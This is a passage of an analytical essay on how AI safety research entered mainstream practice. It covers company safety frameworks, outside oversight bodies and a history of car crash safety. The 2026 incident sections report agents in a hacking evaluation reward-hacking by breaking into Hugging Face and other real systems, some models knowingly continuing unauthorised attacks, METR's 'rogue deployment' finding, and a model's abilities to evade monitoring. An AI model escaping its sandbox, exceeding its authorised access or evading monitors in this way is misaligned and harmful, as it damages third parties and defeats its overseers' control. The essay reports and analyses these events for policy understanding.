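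He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that hospitals or power companies should often use simpler systems built for one job. This is good advice for buyers who have that choice, but it helps less with a model that millions of people already use for purposes its developer never considered, since nobody can design the whole system around it. The model itself also still needs to be studied. If an agent can behave well in tests and later break out of its environment, its hidden tendencies are a danger in almost any system that contains it. Safety engineers have no established method for components that, unlike aircraft parts, can behave this way.

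Dobbe's distinction does help describe which parts of safety research mainstream AI has absorbed. These are the parts that treat the model as a component, by attacking it, defending it, looking inside it and training it to give better answers. This work suits machine-learning researchers because they can do it on a computer and score the results automatically, as they did in nearly all the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. They have taken up much less of the work on users, operators and institutions, which the safety engineers and the ethics researchers both regard as essential. They have also taken up little of the theory of superintelligent agents from which the safety community began.

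### Should the field have a broad definition?

How much of AI safety the mainstream has absorbed depends partly on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They reject a catastrophic definition, which limits the field to disasters that future systems might cause, and an engineering definition, which limits it to the methods of safety engineering. The two philosophers look for the most useful definition, which they say should explain what the central examples of safety research have in common and help to reduce harm.

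They argue that the catastrophic definition doesn't explain what safety research has in common. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models, and a method for understanding or correcting a model has no special connection with extinction. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because both were in its training data, so it would be odd to put the two problems in different fields. The engineering definition leaves out other central work, such as the philosophical question of whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. The broad definition includes all of this, but it still has limits, since research on who may legitimately hold power over others, or on how AI could improve democracy, doesn't mainly aim at reducing harm.

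Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, the catastrophic definition of safety makes it easier for people who already share the community's beliefs to be heard. If two teams run the same experiment on a present model, and only one writes that the result will help control future superintelligence, only that team is doing safety research under this definition. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules about present harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

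People who care most about extinction can object that a broadly defined field will give less money and attention to their problem. According to Krueger, some of them began to say "existential safety" because they feared this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the broad definition does not give extinction a lower priority, but only stops it from getting top priority automatically. They argue that a field that judges projects by how much harm they prevent will choose work on catastrophes if that work would prevent the most harm, and otherwise ought to spend its money on something else. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not prevent the most harm.

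The reply works only if people can judge how much harm a project will prevent. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, a project that reduced it to 4.995% would save 400,000 of the eight billion people alive on average, far more than most projects could. But nobody can check the 5% estimate or will ever be able to check such a small reduction, whereas researchers who halve a chatbot's dangerous medical errors can demonstrate the benefit within a year. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to assess when the system already exists. They give this as a reason to broaden the field, but it also suggests that reviewers in a broad field would favour work on present harms even if distant ones were more important.

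Silva and Oduro's counts give a little evidence on whether this has happened. Agent foundations research still appeared at conferences as the field grew, but almost none of the new effort went into it, and its share fell as research on chatbots grew. Ethics researchers can't have caused this fall, because the counts left out most research on social bias.

A funder that accepts the broad definition of AI safety could still reserve a fixed share of its money for extinction risk, just as a medical charity can reserve part of its budget for rare diseases while accepting that treating common ones is also medicine. The right size for that share depends on how likely people think extinction is, which no definition of AI safety can settle.

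## Safety work inside companies and the outside bodies that check it

AI safety research prevents little harm unless it changes what companies build and release. By 2026 the leading AI companies routinely tested new models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had delayed parts of a major release while it added safeguards. But the companies largely set their own standards, judged whether they had met them, and decided how much outsiders could see.

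### How companies tie safeguards to abilities

A company's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI. These voluntary frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

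OpenAI's version, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from December 2023. It deals only with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company tests each new model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. In each area, a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

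OpenAI often places a model on this scale by comparing it with experts. One biology test has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, scored 56%. Astra passed the threshold on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology. The thresholds for the Critical level are less firmly based. OpenAI admits in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that several of them were difficult to set, and says that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The company still has to judge how high a score is too high, and it is judging its own product.

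A system card is the public report that a company issues with a model, covering the model's abilities, safeguards and known problems. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version, Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards to stop it from performing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

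### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if it paused while competitors carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force it to stop. This incentive matters most when the tests are unclear. Two weeks before dropping the promise, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI that can do AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

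Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and think it better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. Anthropic now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it went ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund welcome both, but complain that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework".

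This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty. It is also evidence that the company thinks it can do little alone, since it no longer promises to stop even if it judges the risk unacceptable. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and an outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in the company's governance, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own rules by finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the deadline to six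 months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July was the ninth, and the fifth that year.

### The break-ins of 2026

Companies often test a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off to find out the most it can do, which makes the test dangerous if the model can get out. In July 2026, AI agents got out of such a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research network and a few other outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release.

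The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Almost all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198, and they looked for the answers on other people's systems. Some noted that this was probably unauthorised and did it anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking and illustrates the idea with the CoastRunners boat, which had circled a lagoon for points ten years earlier but could do no harm outside its game.

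OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed some of the faults and the tests resumed, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alarm on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an AI agent without knowing which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts.

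OpenAI already had automated monitors that read what its models wrote as they reasoned, and these might have caught this. It had applied them to many training runs and to most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not to these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for. Even so, part of the problem was that the company had given its customers protections that it did not use on its own experiments. Alan Chan of GovAI made the same criticism of AI companies in general in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). He added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent where they have been using the model.

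The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's first announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the access open. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, and was discussing an independent review with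 METR. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also lists a temporary halt in training, though the entry is machine-generated.

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair insofar as the models had been given false information, but it doesn't account for everything they did. The oldest of the three models recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. The second suspected that its target was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but warns against concluding much from three cases, since the models also faced different situations.

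After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When the most serious kind of alarm goes off, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision on 27 June. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

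### One model from testing to release

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but the two-week pause covered some of its training. The Preparedness Framework then caused a further delay. On 6 August staff concluded from new tests that they could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. The next day OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

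In one test, staff gave Astra a goal and no expert guidance. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the official version, taking 41 hours in total. Irregular, an outside testing firm, also found Astra much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not cite that result to argue for a lower rating.

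| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Refused hacking requests written to defeat its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into planted targets instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

The last row comes from a simulation of the test that went wrong in July. A score of zero is a good result, but OpenAI had meanwhile been training its models against this kind of behaviour. Six days after the release, it amended the system card to explain how the simulation related to that training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. OpenAI also admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had just extended to customers.

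The safety work changed what customers received. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack on a software flaw, while the version for vetted security specialists completed 92%. The company now monitors Astra's agents for unauthorised actions, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Human feedback training made language models more attractive to customers, whereas the monitoring and safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. OpenAI's use of these measures is therefore better evidence that safety concerns can outweigh convenience.

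OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reports no disagreement between them, so we can't tell whether the group could have blocked a release that the leaders wanted. The effect of the framework is also hard to separate from that of the break-in, because OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny that August and might otherwise have released Astra sooner.

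### Researchers who resigned

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped develop human feedback training. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both men left and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

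Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Computing power is a better guide to whether the work continued, because a company can't provide it by changing job titles. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Leike then joined Anthropic, so he was evidently still willing to do safety research inside a company.

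Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had by then turned against AI data centres, and points out that a warning's reach is not evidence that it is true.

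The reaction of Coxon's colleagues is more informative, because they had little to gain from criticising their employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and had called most current models "pretty well aligned" a year earlier, publicly supported the warning. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers there, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Benton and another researcher, Josh Engels, also resigned in 2026.

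People who resign in public are an unrepresentative sample of safety staff. Staff who think their company is doing well, or who leave for better pay, have little reason to make a public statement. Public resignations may also understate discontent, because unhappy employees can keep quiet to protect their jobs, shares or influence. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If staff have to leave before they can speak freely, the views of those who remain are hard to know.

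Some evidence comes from people who stayed at the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They are a minority of the companies' staff, and someone could sign while approving of their own employer's conduct. But the request is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Both imply that people inside the companies see a need to be able to slow down and do not expect any company to do so alone for long.

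### What outsiders can compel

Most of the organisations that check AI companies depend on the companies' consent.

| Body | What it does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models and investigates incidents | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for the government | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models for the government | Nothing by itself |
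| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarises the evidence for governments | Nothing |
| State of California | Enforces its law on frontier developers | Published frameworks, and regular reports on catastrophic risk |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Access for testing, limits on sale, and fines |
| US Commerce Department | Controls exports | Withdrawal of a model, as it showed in June 2026 |

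METR had the closest view of the companies' unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this finding among its work from March to June, so METR had identified the general danger before the July break-in, though it had no power to make anyone act on it.

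METR is only partly independent of the companies it evaluates. The companies had no editorial control over its report, but they could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's own posts. Companies also provide the access and model usage METR needs for its tests, as it acknowledges on its website. A company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next.

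The British institute is backed by a government but relies on the same goodwill. When it tested Astra, it found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. But its time was limited and it could not finish testing Astra as an agent, the use that matters most for a break-in, so it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. The institute had no legal power to require more time, and OpenAI released Astra anyway, reporting these limitations in the system card.

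Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The 2026 break-ins may be the first serious test of these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. However, the agents escaped during internal testing, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model that a company sells but not the experiments in which the agents escaped.

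California's SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by keeping its commitments vague.

No general US federal law requires developers to test their models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The suspension began on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*,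 and lasted until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

These episodes show that the American government can take a model off the market quickly. They are weaker evidence that it enforces safety, because it has published no standard that a model must meet, whereas car makers can read the crash standards before they design a car. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

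Members of Congress have proposed more formal powers. After the July break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control and put lives or the economy at risk (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Representative Ro Khanna called for certifying new models, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development. Semafor also reports that OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules. But Altman declined an invitation to testify at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September.

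Inspectors would need reliable tests as well as legal powers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the hearing that AI systems' abilities were outpacing alignment and that the tools for detecting misaligned models were getting worse (Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Apollo has an interest in the problem because it offers a monitoring product, but OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning support him.

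Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, favoured making companies pay for the damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his call for new regulation set him against much of his party and the White House. Existing law may already cover some cases. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The group sought an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the break-in was serious. A court can rule on such a claim without judging whether a model is aligned or its tests were adequate, but usually only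 after a break-in has occurred.

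## How car safety research became part of automotive engineering

No federal agency regulated the safety of new American cars until 1966, so carmakers were about as free as AI companies were when those companies wrote their first safety frameworks. By then, researchers outside the industry had spent more than twenty years studying how crashes injure people. Carmakers adopted this work in stages between the mid-1950s and the 1990s. Historians disagree about whether the research, the law, lawsuits, insurers or car buyers did most to make them adopt it.

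### Studying injuries instead of accidents

In the first half of the twentieth century, people who wanted safer roads mostly tried to prevent crashes, but a few doctors focused on the injuries. *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes how Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit, noticed a growing number of head and face injuries from car accidents in the 1930s and took the problem to the manufacturers. According to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, Straith and another physician, C. J. Strickland, campaigned for seat belts and padded dashboards.

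Hugh De Haven, an inventor, did more than anyone to make the subject a science. In 1917, while training as a military pilot, he survived a mid-air collision and a fall of 500 feet. According to Gangloff's *Safety in accidents* (2013), De Haven became convinced in hospital that better engineering would have prevented his worst injuries. He spent years looking for physical reasons why people survived plane crashes, which most people put down to luck. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and was back at work after a day in hospital.

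The explanation is stopping distance. A body that slows evenly from speed v over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. Someone who hits a surface at 50 miles per hour and stops over five inches as it gives way undergoes about 200 times the force of gravity. De Haven concluded in 1942 that people could survive this briefly if the force came from the front, back or side. Someone who slips and hits ice at 15 miles per hour, and whose head stops in a quarter of an inch, undergoes about 360 times the force of gravity. The slower impact is therefore more dangerous, and engineers can save lives by making dashboards that dent when people hit them.

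That year De Haven founded the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical school to study aircraft accidents. The National Research Council gave initial support and the Civil Aeronautics Board agreed to supply accident data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*. New York's chief medical examiner had objected in 1941 that no two people were alike, so nobody could generalise from one person's injuries to another's. The project dealt with this by using a standard form for reporting crashes, which let its staff compare many cases, according to Ramsey (2015) in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*. In 1953 De Haven set up a second project at Cornell to study car accidents.

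Researchers came to describe a car crash as two collisions. The car hits something, and a moment later the people inside hit the car. Preventing the first collision depends on drivers, roads and brakes, while the injuries from the second depend largely on how the interior is designed.

John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested what the body could stand by riding rocket sleds himself. By May 1948 he had made 16 rides facing backwards, at up to 35 times the force of gravity, double the limit people had assumed. In 1954 he went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, with an average deceleration of about 21 times gravity and a peak of over 40. He noticed that the Air Force was losing nearly as many men in car accidents as in plane crashes, according to the Stapp Association's *About John P. Stapp*. He began crashing salvaged cars with dummies in them, and volunteers tested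 seat belts at up to 28 times gravity.

Automotive engineers took an interest early. In 1955 the Society of Automotive Engineers, their professional body, had just formed a committee on seat belts and asked to see Stapp's work. His demonstration for them on 17 May became the first Stapp Car Crash Conference, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Stapp Car Crash Conferences*. The 1963 meeting produced 46 papers, according to wbldb's *Proceedings of the Stapp Car Crash Conference*. The conference held its 69th meeting in November 2025. In *Injury Biomechanics at The University of Michigan*, Melvin (2010) traces the origin of injury biomechanics as an engineering discipline to Stapp's experiments in the 1950s and the national concern about car crashes in the 1960s.

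### How injury records changed the design of cars

Better door latches were the first big success. Cornell's records showed that people were safer staying in the car during a crash, although many believed it was safer to be "thrown clear." In accidents that injured someone, one or both front doors opened in about 44% of cars, and about 13% of the occupants were thrown out. Of those, 12.1% died, compared with 2.5% of the people who stayed inside. The old latches held a door against forces from above and from the side, but not against forces along the length of the car. American manufacturers added a metal stop to resist these forces on their 1956 models, ten years before any federal law required it.

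*Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles*, by Garrett of the Cornell project, then checked whether the new latches worked. It compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones, all from accidents with at least one injury, and matched them for speed, type of car and point of impact.

| Event | Reduction in the newer cars |
|---|---|
| A front door opening | 33% |
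| An occupant thrown out through a door | 40% |
| A dangerous or fatal injury | 12% |

Garrett estimated that the latches would save about 1,800 lives a year once every car had them. Newer cars differed from older ones in other ways too, but people who stayed inside suffered about as many serious injuries in both, which suggests that the benefit came from the latches. The study may have understated that benefit, because accidents in which a latch kept everyone in the car unhurt never entered the records.

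Seat belts were harder because people had to buy them and then wear them. In a 1960 study of 54,000 vehicles in California accidents, belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35%. But only 3% of the cars had belts, and only a third of the people who had them wore them, so they protected about one person in a hundred.

Rigid steering columns endangered drivers because they pointed at the chest. General Motors designed a crash sled in 1960 and installed it at Wayne State University's medical centre in Detroit, and tests with human corpses had begun by 1963. Stack reports in *The Evolution of Vehicle Safety and Crashworthiness*, General Motors' own account, that the body could withstand a force of 340 kilograms concentrated in one place, or 950 kilograms if the steering wheel and hub spread it out. Engineers used these figures to design padding and a column that absorbed energy when the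 driver hit it. Three of the four big American car companies introduced such columns in autumn 1966.

### Ford and the claim that safety doesn't sell

Ford had already tried to sell safety. In September 1955 it invited guests to its test track in Dearborn, near Detroit, and crashed two cars carrying early dummies into each other. Ford says its engineers had been thinking since the early 1950s about how to "package the passenger", as one packs a fragile object. The 1956 models had a steering wheel with a recessed hub, stronger door latches and a mirror that broke away on impact. Padded dashboards were also available, and seat belts were a $9 option, according to *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's note on the sales brochure.

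The advertisements stopped after a few months, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The sales figures are poor evidence for this. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, on the enthusiasts' site Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to Chevrolet, its main rival, in 1956 and the years that followed. Curbside Classic, another enthusiasts' site, lists competing explanations for why the campaign ended, including a story that General Motors executives persuaded Ford to drop the subject. At most, the episode shows that one campaign didn't win many customers from Chevrolet, which was also fitting better latches that year.

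Carmakers also argued that cars were not the problem. *Design Factors in Automotive Safety* (1956), an engineering paper, reported that vehicle failures accounted for only 14% of accidents on the Pennsylvania Turnpike over 13 years. This may well have been correct, but it doesn't explain why people die in crashes. Jameson Wetmore, a historian of technology, argues in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) that whoever defined the risk had an advantage in deciding who should deal with it. Defining the risk as crashing made drivers mainly responsible, while defining it as injury made the manufacturer responsible as well, however badly the customer drove.

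### Nader and the 1966 Act

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made the second definition popular. He had read De Haven's paper on falls as a first-year law student in the mid-1950s. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs and included a chapter on the second collision. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. In a later tribute, *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader called Cornell's car studies "the spark" for the political campaign. He said lawmakers were impressed by how much the researchers had done on a tiny budget while Detroit did nothing. The claim about Detroit is unfair, given the latches and the sled.

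Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and required it to set safety standards for all new vehicles. The standards had to be practicable and objective, and to meet the need for safety. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, say that Congress meant the agency to force companies to develop technology they would not otherwise pursue, with cost as a secondary concern. Congress added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought.

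The agency's first head was William Haddon, a doctor who thought of crashes as a public health problem. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from about the end of 1967, he divided the subject into three phases. Drunk driving and bad brakes matter before a crash, doors and steering columns during it, and ambulances afterwards. He also responded to the objection that crashes were too rare to design for, estimating that at least one car in five would at some time injure an occupant against its interior. He pointed out that society had gone to great lengths to prevent polio, even though fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the virus had developed the disease.

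The first federal standards took effect in January 1968. They covered steering columns, windscreens, door latches and seat belts, and turned the findings of the previous fifteen years into legal requirements. Most of the technology already existed. Carmakers had introduced a safer laminated windscreen in autumn 1965, before the Act passed, and the new steering columns in the months after.

Haddon was too optimistic about the new steering columns. Preliminary research suggested that they were reducing driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80%. With decades of crash data, NHTSA later estimated that they reduced driver deaths in frontal crashes by 12%. The two figures may not cover quite the same injuries, but a gap that large is a good reason to keep checking a safety feature after it goes on sale, as Garrett had done with the latches.

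### The fight over airbags

In March 1970 the Transportation Department announced plans to require airbags starting in 1972. Airbags work without the occupant doing anything, so they seemed to solve the problem of unused seat belts. According to Retro Report, carmakers said airbags were too expensive and too experimental.

Carmakers also went to court. An industry executive reportedly said that if companies tied regulators up in enough little things, "they never get to the big ones". Chrysler challenged the rule and won in 1972. The judges found that NHTSA's crash test was not objective enough, because the test dummy was specified too loosely to guarantee that two laboratories would get the same result. The agency lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst point out that judges wanted evidence from real roads that a technology was practicable,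 which the agency could hardly supply for technology it was still trying to introduce.

The Chrysler ruling left one alternative to airbags in place, a device that stopped a car from starting until people in the front had fastened their belts. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models. Supporters had estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year, but drivers hated it and complained to Congress. In 1974, Congress banned the device, along with any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

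General Motors offered airbags as an option from 1974. The Carter administration revived a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Reagan administration cancelled it. In 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary. As a compromise, the Transportation Department then required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts, starting with some 1987 models, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to support such laws, and New York passed the first in 1984.

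By the late 1980s carmakers were installing airbags by the million. On 12 March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons collided in Virginia, the first recorded crash in which airbags protected both drivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*. Both walked away with minor injuries, though only one was wearing a seat belt. In 1991 Congress ordered airbags for all new cars, and the requirement took full effect with the 1998 models, 26 years later than originally planned.

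The companies' technical worries had some basis. In the mid-1990s critics blamed airbags for dozens of deaths, many of them of children or small adults, and manufacturers redesigned the airbags for 1998 and 1999. But the delay probably caused far more deaths than it prevented, since carmakers could have found the fault earlier by fitting airbags to more cars.

### Crash ratings and lawsuits

In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars and publishing the results, which it now gives as star ratings. This let it influence design without having to win in court. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a test in which only part of the car's front hit a barrier, so less of the structure absorbed the impact. A car could pass every federal standard and still do badly on this test, which was filmed for television.

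The ratings reflect real differences in how well cars protect their drivers. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* cites a study of head-on collisions between 1978 and 1992, in which drivers of highly rated cars were less likely to die. European researchers found a similar difference for severe and fatal injuries, but not for minor ones. Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which would make those cars look safer than they are in a simple comparison of death rates. Comparing cars in the same kind of crash partly removes this bias.

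Lawyers also put pressure on manufacturers. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about a General Motors steering column, that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect people in a collision, even if the car's design didn't cause the collision. Since the early 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), people have been able to sue for the additional injury that a defect caused during a crash, so manufacturers could have to pay for injuries from the second collision. By then the science was good enough for an expert witness to say which injuries a better design would have prevented.

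### How much safer driving became

The usual measure is the number of deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. The official American figures include pedestrians and cyclists.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
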